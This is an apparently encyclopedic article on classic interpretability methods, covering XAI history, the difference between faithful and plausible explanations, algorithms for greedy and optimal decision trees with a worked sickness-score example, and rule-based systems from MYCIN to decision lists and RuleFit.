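# Landmark interpretability methods: decision trees, rule-based systems, generalised additive models, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

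## How a model's prediction can be explained

Interpretability is the study of how people can understand why a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. The field is also called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Six families of methods dominate its classic literature. Decision trees, rule-based systems and generalised additive models are models simple enough for a person to read. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are procedures for explaining models too complex to read.

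Much of the demand for explanations comes from decisions about people. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that had no access to their ethnicity. The program still discriminated against ethnic minorities and women, because surnames and places of birth carried much of the same information. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) recounts the case as an early warning. Anyone who could see which entries on the form lowered an applicant's score would have had a fair chance of noticing the discrimination.

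### What a model is, and why some cannot be read

A model is a function that takes a list of facts about one case, called features, and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a number (a risk, a price) or a label ("will repay", "cat"). For a hospital patient, the features might be age, temperature and whether there is a cough; for a text they are typically the words, and for a photograph the pixels. Guidotti and colleagues write this as *b*(*x*) = *ŷ*, where *b* is the model, *x* is the record it is applied to and *ŷ* is the predicted value.

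A learning algorithm finds *b* by searching a class of functions for one that fits past cases with known outcomes. This search is called training. Developers then check *b* on cases they kept out of training.

Some classes of functions give more readable results than others. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Each weight can be understood by itself, for example as the number of points of risk added per year of age. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the temperature above 38?", and a reader can follow one branch to its end.

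Reading the tests in a decision tree is no longer a practical way to explain a prediction when a model combines many trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes the two usual ways to combine them. A random forest trains each tree on a different part of the data and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by those before it, and adds up the outputs. If a forest has 1,000 trees and each makes ten tests before it reaches an answer, one prediction rests on 10,000 tests, which are too many for anyone to hold in mind even though each is easy to read.

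Neural networks are even harder to explain. A network passes its input through layers of units, and each connection between units has a weight. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units, fully connected, have a million weights between them. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025) writes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a widely used textbook on interpretability, that a person has no chance of following the exact path from input to output.

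Networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because the effect of one weight depends on many others. As a result, features interact, meaning that the effect of two or more together is not the sum of their separate effects. Seet and colleagues add that a single unit often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so a reader cannot go through the network unit by unit and note what each is for.

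Such a model is usually called a black box. The term also covers models that their owners keep secret, even simple ones.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

One way to make predictions explainable is to train only models that people can read. The learning algorithm then searches a restricted class of models, and the trained model is its own explanation. Researchers call these models "inherently interpretable" or "glass-box". Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers recognised a small set of them: decision trees, rules and linear models. Generalised additive models extend linear models by replacing each feature's fixed weight with a curve.

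Readability is a matter of degree. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest cases, such as a very short tree or a linear model with few weights. In a regression with hundreds of features, one can still read any single coefficient, but not the whole model. Researchers usually use size as a rough measure of readability, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of non-zero weights. Readability also depends on the reader. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include the audience in their definition of explainability, since a model that is clear to a statistician may be opaque to a patient.

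The alternative to using an interpretable model is post hoc explanation, which means training whatever model predicts best and explaining it afterwards. The explanation can be a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, or a set of attributions, which are numbers that measure each feature's contribution to one prediction. The two approaches overlap. Molnar points out that in a linear regression, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, the same quantities that SHAP computes for black boxes.

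Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction. A small decision tree provides both, since the full diagram is global and the branch a patient follows is local. For a black box, the choice matters because a feature can have little effect overall but determine an individual prediction. A penicillin allergy, for example, may hardly affect a treatment model's predictions on average, because few patients have one, but still determine the prediction for a patient who does. A doctor treating that patient needs the local explanation, while a developer looking for systematic errors will probably start with a global one.

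Post hoc methods also differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs. The user alters some inputs, records how the predictions change and summarises the changes. The same procedure therefore works on a forest, a neural network or a commercial system that the user can reach only through a web form. However, the user must be allowed to submit as many inputs as the method needs and must know which features the model uses. Guidotti and colleagues raised both conditions in 2018 and found too little written about either to survey. Model-specific methods use the model's internals. For a neural network, these may include the weights and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Gradients take little computation and give information about every pixel of an image at once, but only someone who has access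 to the model itself can compute them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A post hoc explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Many earlier papers had conflated the two.

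An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people have written could attach a reason to each output of a classifier. The reasons would sound right because they imitate human reasons, but nothing would guarantee that they match the classifier's computation. The 2024 paper *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* argues that the explanations language models give of their own answers are similarly plausible but not necessarily faithful, and attributes this to the way developers train these models.

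Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes shows how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. The judge would be weighing factors that played no part in the prediction, with no reason to doubt them.

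An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. (How the system would detect errors is left unspecified, but any slight correlation with the model's correctness would be enough.) Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights contain no information about which words the model used. Better decisions are therefore evidence only that an explanation is useful, which may be all that some users want. Asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness does not work either, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

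A more direct test is fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as the accuracy with which a surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. Low fidelity is a clear sign that a surrogate is unreliable, but even a surrogate with high fidelity may use different features from the black box. Suppose a black box relies on temperature, and every feverish patient in the available data also has a fast pulse. A surrogate that uses only pulse could therefore match every prediction.

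In another test, called erasure, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently to the prediction. The assumption fails when those parts interact. They also expect that no explanation simpler than its model will be faithful for every input, because simplifying loses information, and that a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This seems more useful than requiring complete faithfulness, because every post hoc method would fail that requirement and researchers would have no basis for choosing among them.

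Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." In a small decision tree, for example, the branch a patient follows is the computation, so showing that branch can't misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg nonetheless warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without checking it, because researchers have applied it to neural network components whose faithfulness later work questioned.

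### How "explainable AI" became a field

Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, could explain how they had arrived at a diagnosis. The phrase "explainable AI" and its abbreviation, XAI, were in print by 2004. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used the phrase for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army company commanders. After a mission, the player could click on any computer-controlled soldier and pick questions from a menu about what the platoon was doing. The soldiers followed a hierarchy of tasks that programmers had built by hand, so the system could draw on an orderly chain of reasons, which a model trained on data does not provide.

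The term "explainable artificial intelligence" spread with a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed questions that users of opaque systems could not get answered, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme began in May 2017 and was to run for four years. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), eleven teams developed explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation.

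DARPA pursued three strategies. "Interpretable models" covered techniques for learning more structured models, and Gunning and Aha give a form of rule list as an early example. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a black box from outside to infer an approximate, explainable model. Their example is the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features. The slides also contained a much-copied chart on which accuracy falls as explainability rises, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart is labelled "notional" and illustrates an impression rather than measurements. Researchers still dispute whether accuracy requires black boxes.

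Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's effectiveness has to be measured on people, by their satisfaction, trust, task performance and mental model of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that satisfaction and task performance cannot establish faithfulness. One measure on DARPA's list, whether users can predict what the system will do next, comes closer because a misleading account of the model should eventually lead to wrong predictions.

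The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, added to the interest in explanations. Some legal scholars read its clauses on automated decisions as a right to an explanation, though others dispute how far the clauses reach. As publications multiplied, researchers began to classify them in surveys. Guidotti and colleagues grouped methods by the problem they solve: imitating a whole black box, explaining one of its outcomes, inspecting its behaviour, or designing a transparent model from the start. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 works, which they divided into transparent models and post hoc techniques, and dated the spread of interest through the research community to 2017. The literature has kept growing since. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) counted 8,097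 publications in 2025 that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in their title, abstract or keywords.

### What the six families assume

Molnar's overview puts all six families in one framework. They differ most in their assumptions. In the table, "Kernel SHAP" is the version of SHAP that works on any model, and "background data" are the examples a method averages over when it treats a feature as unknown.

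| Family | What the method needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Only the model, which is itself the explanation | The tree is small enough to follow |
| Rule-based systems | Only the model, which is itself the explanation | The rules are few and short enough to check |
| Generalised additive models | Only the model, which is itself the explanation | A sum of one curve per feature, with few or no interactions, fits the data well |
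| LIME | Outputs for chosen inputs | A simple model can imitate the black box near one input |
| SHAP | Outputs for chosen inputs and background data (Kernel SHAP); faster versions also use the model's structure | Averaging over background data is a fair substitute for not knowing a feature |
| Saliency maps | Weights and gradients | Sensitivity to small changes in a pixel indicates that pixel's importance |

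### The sickness score

An example from Lundberg and Lee's paper is small enough to work through by hand with each of these methods. A model computes a "sickness score" from two features, fever and cough, each present or absent. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 with exactly one, and 2 with both.

| | No cough | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| **No fever** | 0 | 5 |
| **Fever** | 5 | 2 |

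This scoring is medically odd, but its four numbers show a strong interaction between fever and cough. Fever adds five points to the score if the patient has no cough and subtracts three if the patient has one. The patient whose score is to be explained has both symptoms and a score of 2. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people online to divide the credit for that score between the two symptoms.

A tree, a set of rules or an additive model has to reproduce the four values in a form that a person can read. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps start from a model that already produces those values and have to explain the 2. The definition doesn't specify how common each symptom is or whether the symptoms tend to occur together, so any method that averages over patients also has to make assumptions about both.

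## Decision trees

In a decision tree, each case starts at the root, the question at the top. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Most trees ask about one feature at a time and have two branches per question. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path from root to leaf. With two branches per question, a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves.

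Every possible case ends in exactly one leaf, and all cases in a leaf get the same prediction. In classification, this is the most common class among the training cases in that leaf. In regression, where the prediction is a number, it is the average target value of those training cases.

### How a tree grows

The usual algorithm builds the tree from the root down. It starts with all the training cases in one group and lists the candidate splits. For a numeric feature, it sorts the cases by value and considers a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, so 100 different temperatures give 99 candidates. It scores the candidates from every feature by how well they separate the outcomes and divides the cases using the best one. It then repeats the procedure within each of the two groups. A group becomes a leaf when all its cases have the same outcome, or when it reaches a limit set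 by the developer, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases.

This procedure is called greedy because it takes the split that looks best at each step and never goes back. Its advantage is speed. According to *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), sorting *n* cases takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, after which each level of the tree needs only a linear scan.

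To score a split, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is, called its impurity. With *p*ₖ for the share of the group that belongs to class *k*, the two common measures for classification are:

- Gini impurity = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²
- Entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Gini impurity is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different classes. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state a case's class. Both are zero when the group contains only one class and highest when all classes are equally common. The score of a split is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the new groups, weighted by their size. For regression, the usual measure is squared error, Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)², where *ȳ* is the group's average outcome, and the algorithm adds up the errors of the new groups.

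Counting misclassified cases often fails to distinguish a useful split from a useless one. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, and a split produces one group of 50 with 6 ill and another of 50 with 24 ill. Most patients in both groups are healthy, so the tree still predicts "healthy" for everyone and still makes 30 mistakes. But Gini impurity falls from 0.42 to 0.36, and entropy from 0.88 to 0.76, because the split concentrates the ill patients in one group, where a later split may separate them from the healthy ones.

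### From AID to C4.5

Morgan and Sonquist published the first tree-growing algorithm, AID (Automatic Interaction Detection), in 1963 to analyse survey data. AID predicted numbers, and Kass adapted it for classification in 1980 under the name CHAID. In 1984 Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which makes only two-way splits. It normally chooses splits by Gini impurity when predicting classes and by squared error when predicting numbers.

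Quinlan's ID3 (1986) used entropy instead. His algorithms can also give a categorical feature one branch per value, which causes a problem when the feature has many values. Splitting on a patient number, for example, puts each patient in a separate group and reduces entropy to zero, but it does not help predict anything about new patients. Quinlan's successor to ID3, C4.5 (1993), therefore divides the fall in entropy by the entropy of the split itself, which is large when a split makes many small groups. *ACT* (2025) gives this "gain ratio" and the multiway splits as the main differences from CART. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) traces all three algorithms to an earlier recursive procedure, Hunt's algorithm.

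### The sickness score as a tree

Despite its name, AID can miss a strong interaction because it grows trees greedily. For example, four equally likely patients, one for each combination of fever and cough, might have scores of 0, 5, 5 and 2. The average score is 3, so a tree with a single leaf predicts 3 for everyone, and its total squared error is 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18.

Splitting on fever gives two groups. The patients without fever score 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5 and a squared error of 12.5. Those with fever score 5 and 2, with an average of 3.5 and an error of 4.5. The total is 17, so the split has removed one eighteenth of the error. Splitting on cough gives the same figures, because the two symptoms play identical roles in the score. But if the tree then asks about the other symptom in both groups, every patient has a leaf of their own and the error is 0:

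```
Fever?
├── no:   Cough?   no → 0    yes → 5
└── yes:  Cough?   no → 5    yes → 2
```

An algorithm set to stop when no split removes at least a tenth of the error would not make even the first split, and would predict 3 for everyone. The split on fever is useful only because of the splits that follow it, but a greedy algorithm evaluates each split alone. If patients with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2, the first split would not reduce the error at all, which would be 25 both before and after it.

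### Pruning

CART deals with this by growing a large tree first and cutting it back afterwards. To decide what to cut, it adds a charge of α for every leaf:

cost of a tree = error + α × number of leaves

For each question in the tree, CART calculates how much the error would rise, per leaf saved, if a single leaf replaced that question and everything below it. It makes the replacement with the smallest rise per leaf, then repeats the process. In the sickness tree, removing the cough question for patients with fever adds 4.5 to the error and saves one leaf. Removing the cough question for patients without fever adds 12.5 and also saves one leaf. Removing all the questions adds 18 and saves three leaves, or 6 per leaf. CART therefore removes the cough question for patients with fever first, once α exceeds 4.5. Removing the remaining questions would then add 13.5 and save two leaves, or 6.75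 per leaf, so CART removes them once α exceeds 6.75.

| Leaves | Smallest squared error | Cost at α = 2 | Cost at α = 5 | Cost at α = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 23 | **25** |
| 2 | 17 | 21 | 27 | 31 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | **19.5** | 25.5 |
| 4 | 0 | **8** | 20 | 28 |

The bold figures mark the tree with the lowest penalised error for each value of α. A two-leaf tree is never the best choice, but a greedy algorithm has to pass through two leaves to reach three or four. At α = 2, a greedy algorithm that stopped whenever a split did not lower the penalised error would remain at 20, even though another tree achieves 8.

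In practice, CART chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training cases into several parts, grows and prunes a tree on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this with each part in turn. It then uses the α with the lowest average error.

Pruning removes questions from the bottom of a tree, so it can't replace a bad one at the top. With hundreds of patients and dozens of features, some irrelevant feature may well reduce the error by more than an eighteenth by chance, and greedy growth would then put it at the root ahead of fever and cough. As Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, the algorithm may then need many more splits to correct the mistake, and the resulting tree is less accurate and harder to read.

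### Searching for the best small tree

The alternative is to search over whole trees. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open question. The number of candidate trees also grows rapidly with depth. For ten yes/no features, Hu and colleagues count 1,000 trees of depth up to two, about 5 million of depth up to three, and about 10²¹ of depth up to four.

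Hu and colleagues look for the tree that minimises

*R* = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty per leaf. It is essentially CART's pruning criterion, but their algorithm applies it to all possible trees and not only to cut-down versions of one greedy tree.

They use branch and bound, which discards large families of candidates at once, to avoid examining every tree. The algorithm stores the best tree found so far. In each partly built tree, it marks some leaves as final and allows the others to split further. The mistakes in the final leaves can't go away, and the number of leaves can only increase, so together these two quantities give a lower bound on *R* for every tree that could grow from this one.

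Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far misclassifies 15% of cases with five leaves, so that *R* = 0.20. A candidate with four leaves has already misclassified 17% of all cases in the leaves it has declared final. Its bound is 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, so the algorithm can discard it and every tree grown from it. If the candidate had misclassified 15.5% instead, its bound would be 0.195, which is below 0.20. But any tree grown from it would have at least one more leaf, and so a bound of at least 0.205, so the algorithm could still discard all its descendants.

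Other bounds follow from the penalty alone. One is that at least a share 2λ of the training cases must reach every split in an optimal tree. Merging the two leaves below a split reduces the penalty by λ and, with two classes, adds mistakes on at most half of the cases there. If fewer cases reach the split, merging therefore lowers the total of error and penalty. Hu and colleagues also prove a result that addresses the difficulty with the sickness score. When a split reduces the error by no more than λ, the algorithm must still go on to split at least one of the new leaves, because the gain may come later.

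Later algorithms save more work by reusing results. The patients with fever and a cough are the same people whichever symptom the tree tests first, so the algorithm can find the best subtree for them once and store it. GOSDT (2020), a successor to Hu and colleagues' algorithm, and STreeD (2023) both do this.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, gain speed by giving up some of the guarantee of optimality. They found that greedy choices do the most harm near the root and little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches exhaustively over the top levels of the tree, assuming that all splits below are greedy. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. With a maximum depth of five and an exhaustive search of the top two levels, SPLIT took about 10 seconds on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington DC, while GOSDT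 took about 1,000. Their losses on new cases, counting both errors and the penalty for leaves, were similar.

LicketySPLIT, an even faster variant, chooses at each step the split that would be best if all later splits were greedy. It usually took about one second on the same data. This limited lookahead is enough for the sickness score, because once fever is at the root, greedy growth finds the cough questions. Babbar and colleagues also prove that, for any depth limit, there are datasets on which SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy tree is little better than chance.

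*Branches* (Chaouki, Read and Bifet, 2024) also guarantees an optimal tree but searches in a different order. STreeD explores one line of splits to its full depth before trying another, whereas the Branches algorithm always expands the partial tree with the most promising bound. This bound optimistically assumes that one more split would classify every case in a group correctly. Suppose a group contains 3% of all cases, and predicting its majority class gets 2.5% of all cases right. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per split, splitting the group could score at most 3% − 1% = 2%, which is less than 2.5%, so the group can become a leaf without further search.

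Chaouki and colleagues gave each algorithm five minutes per dataset. The table shows a selection of their results, with accuracy on the training data.

| Dataset | STreeD | GOSDT | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 94.5%, 19 splits, 207 s | 94.5%, 19 splits, 58 s | 94.5%, 19 splits, 16 s |
| Monk2 | no tree in time | 100%, 32 splits, 92 s | 100%, 32 splits, 14 s |
| Nursery | no tree in time | 83.5%, 7 splits, unfinished | 84.2%, 7 splits, 25 s |
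| Car evaluation | no tree in time | 86.9%, 14 splits, 21 s | 86.9%, 14 splits, 27 s |
| Mushroom | 98.5%, 3 splits, 11 s | 94.5%, 2 splits, unfinished | 98.5%, 3 splits, unfinished |

For tic-tac-toe, nursery and car evaluation, the figures use data with one category of each feature dropped, which makes the search easier. On the mushroom data, Branches had found the optimal tree when time ran out but had not proved that it was optimal. The comparison puts STreeD at some disadvantage, because it needs a depth limit and was given one of 20, which allows trees far deeper than anyone would want to read. The accuracies show only how well each algorithm solved its optimisation problem, since nobody tested these trees on new cases.

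Branches can also handle splits with more than two branches. On the mushroom data, one such split reached the same 98.5% in 0.15 seconds.

### Whether optimal trees are better

For years, studies disagreed about whether searching for an optimal tree improves predictions. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new cases, but Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in 2021 that CART often did better. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed these comparisons and found that they differed mainly in how they limited CART's depth. The studies that favoured optimal trees usually held CART to the same small depth, while those that favoured CART let it grow without a depth limit.

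They then ran the largest comparison so far, using STreeD and CART on 109 real datasets with two classes each, and tuned the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. This supports Bertsimas and Dunn's claim, but only when both kinds of tree have the same depth limit. Without a limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. The advantage of optimal trees is therefore mostly that they are easier to read. Someone who cares only about accuracy would do better with a random forest than with either kind of tree.

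Van der Linden and colleagues also found that the gap did not close as data accumulated, contrary to what Costa and Pedreira had suggested in 2023. In one experiment they generated data from random trees of depth three, with up to eight leaves. Given more than 1,000 cases, both methods reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves on average and the optimal trees used eight. When they limited CART's depth, its accuracy levelled off at 98% however many cases it received, because more data only reinforced the same greedy choices. On a real dataset about electricity, the two methods were about equally accurate with 10,000 training cases, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

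A thorough search can also overfit, as Dietterich warned in 1995, meaning that it finds patterns that exist only in the training data. Optimal trees did this only on small datasets when their size was not tuned. With tuning, they handled noise in both the features and the outcomes better than CART did.

Van der Linden and colleagues also found that optimal trees were significantly less accurate on new cases when they minimised Gini impurity or a similar measure than when they minimised the number of mistakes. Some researchers had argued that optimal trees should minimise impurity, as greedy ones do. But greedy algorithms seem to need impurity measures only because they choose each split without considering later ones.

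Optimal search remains practical only for shallow trees and moderate numbers of features. At depth four, STreeD finished within minutes on 100,000 cases with 250 yes/no features, or on a million cases with 150. Greedy growth easily handles far larger problems.

### Size and instability

A tree becomes too large to read long before it stops being useful for prediction. It can have 32 leaves at depth five and 1,024 at depth ten. On the largest datasets in van der Linden and colleagues' study, CART without a depth limit grew trees with up to tens of thousands of nodes. A reader can still follow one case down such a tree, but can't take in the whole tree. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. In one of them, by Zhou and colleagues (2018), deep trees were easier to understand than shallow ones with the same number of leaves, so the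 number of leaves may matter more than the depth.

Some simple patterns need very large trees. Suppose an alarm should sound when an odd number of ten symptoms is present. Changing any one symptom changes the answer, so every path has to test all ten, and the tree needs 1,024 leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative, the decision diagram, in which separate branches can rejoin. A diagram for the alarm only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs just 19 tests in total.

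Trees are also unstable. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) explains that a small change in the training data can produce a drastically different tree, although with plenty of data the different trees will perform about equally well. In the sickness score example, fever and cough tie for the first split. Raising the score of the patient with only a fever from 5 to 5.1 would put fever first, while making the same change for the patient with only a cough would put cough first. In the full tree this hardly affects the predictions. But after pruning to three leaves, the fever-first tree predicts about 3.5 for a patient who has only a fever, while the cough-first tree predicts 5. A difference of 0.1 in one training case can therefore change another prediction by about 1.5.

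Searching for the optimal decision tree doesn't seem to improve stability much. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which studies trees that predict the time until an event such as death, reports that small changes to the training data affected optimal and greedy trees similarly. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) proposes a method that measures the distance between two trees by finding the best match between their paths, then uses these distances to pick the most stable tree from a collection.

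### Redundant conditions and equivalent trees

Some of the conditions on the path that a case follows through a decision tree may be irrelevant to its prediction, so the path is not always an accurate list of reasons. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) showed in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that such conditions are common.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a patient's sickness score is above 0, which is true of anyone with a fever or a cough. A tree might test for fever first, return "yes" for everyone who has one, and test the rest for cough. A patient with a cough but no fever then reaches the leaf through two conditions, "no fever" and "cough". The cough alone is enough for a "yes", but anyone who read the path as an explanation would think the absence of fever also mattered. Izza and colleagues give algorithms that remove such redundant conditions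 in polynomial time.

The clinic could also use a tree that asks about cough first and gives the same answer for every possible patient. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two such trees predictively equivalent. Most learning algorithms pick one arbitrarily, and a reader may then see meaning in the order of the questions.

The order of the splits also affects Gini importance, a popular measure that adds up, for each feature, the reduction in Gini impurity at the splits that use it. McTavish and colleagues compared two trees for the rule "yes if both features are present", with each feature present in half of the cases. Each tree gave one feature twice the importance of the other, but which feature ranked higher depended on the tree. The same happens with the clinic's two trees. The effect is even larger in the full sickness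 tree with squared error. The sickness score treats the two symptoms alike, but with fever at the root, fever gets credit for 1 point of the 18 and cough for the other 17, and with cough at the root the figures are reversed.

In a larger test, McTavish and colleagues generated data with 12 features, ten of which determined the outcome. They grew three equivalent trees using the same greedy algorithm with different random seeds. Each feature's importance varied widely between the trees, and some of the ten useful features scored almost as low as the two useless ones. Measures that depend only on a model's outputs, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, avoid this particular problem because equivalent trees have identical outputs.

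Equivalent trees are very common among good trees. McTavish and colleagues listed every near-optimal tree of depth up to three (the Rashomon set) for COMPAS, a dataset about whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison. They found 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 different sets of decisions. A follow-up, *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), reduced the 2,135 to 641. The earlier method treated "under 30" and "under 40" as unrelated questions, so it counted two trees as different even if they disagreed only about people who were under 30 but not under 40, which is impossible. The 2026 method excludes such cases.

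The earlier 2025 method checked two trees for equivalence by rewriting each as the shortest possible logical formula and comparing the formulas, which can take exponential time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) showed in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the check can be done in polynomial time, and that the earlier method could overlook equivalent trees if its software did not run the same way every time. Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, although the 2026 algorithm handles shallow trees in well under a second.

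Even so, the logical formula is useful. For the clinic's tree it is just "fever or cough", with no order of questions and no redundant conditions. It can also give an answer when information is missing. If nobody has taken the patient's temperature, the fever-first tree cannot get past its root, but the formula still gives "yes" for anyone who coughs. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the values of every feature in four datasets and compared the two ways of using the same CART trees. Without filling in any missing values, the formulas gave an answer for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the paths did.

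## Rule lists, rule sets and scoring systems

A rule pairs a condition with a conclusion, such as "if the patient has a fever and a cough, predict flu". Every path through a decision tree is a rule. Rule-based systems don't arrange their rules in a tree, so the rules can overlap, come in a fixed order or carry weights. People wrote the first rule-based systems by hand, and algorithms that learn rules from data came later.

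### MYCIN and hand-written rules

Edward Shortliffe and others developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the early 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind severe infections and choose antibiotics. It contained several hundred rules. Under one rule, if a patient had a blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence that the organism was *Bacteroides*, with a strength, or "certainty factor", of 0.7.

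MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify it and checked whether their conditions held, often by using other rules. When no rule could settle a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

A chain of rules connected every question to the goal, and MYCIN explained its reasoning by showing parts of that chain. If it asked where a sample came from, the doctor could reply "why", and the program printed the rule that needed the answer. The doctor could also ask "how" it had reached a conclusion and see the rules that led to it. MYCIN translated the rules into ordinary English and, as Darlington notes, added certainty factors so that doctors could judge how firm the advice was. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a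 program that can explain its actions. Almost all commercial software for building expert systems adopted MYCIN's approach to explanation.

These were the first widely known machine explanations, and they were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it had used. But they could not justify those rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules linked observations to hypotheses but left out the knowledge of disease that supported the links. For example, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children need not mention that the drug discolours growing teeth. When the developers built a teaching program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN, they were surprised by how little its explanations helped students.

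### Lists, sets, weights and points

Learned rules come in several forms, which differ mainly in how they treat a case that satisfies more than one rule.

In a decision list, which Rivest introduced in 1987, the rules have an order and the first one that applies makes the prediction. A final "else" covers everyone left over. The sickness score takes three lines:

```
if no fever and no cough   → 0
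else if fever and cough    → 2
else                       → 5
```

The tree for the same score needed four leaves. Any tree can be rewritten as a list with one rule per path, and any list is a tree that branches on only one side. But lists are more expressive for a given size. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites Rivest's proof that lists whose rules have up to *k* conditions can represent every function that trees of depth *k* can, as well as some that those trees can't.

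A rule set has no order, so each rule has to be correct on its own. The last line of the list becomes two rules, "fever and no cough → 5" and "cough and no fever → 5". If the first were shortened to "fever → 5", a patient with both symptoms would match both that rule and "fever and cough → 2", and the system would need a way to choose between them.

A weighted rule ensemble adds up the contributions of all the rules that apply. The best-known example is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008. It grows many trees, turns the paths into yes/no features and fits a linear model to these and the original features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. In this form, the sickness score could be

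score = 5 × [fever] + 5 × [cough] − 8 × [fever and cough]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A patient with both symptoms gets 5 + 5 − 8 = 2.

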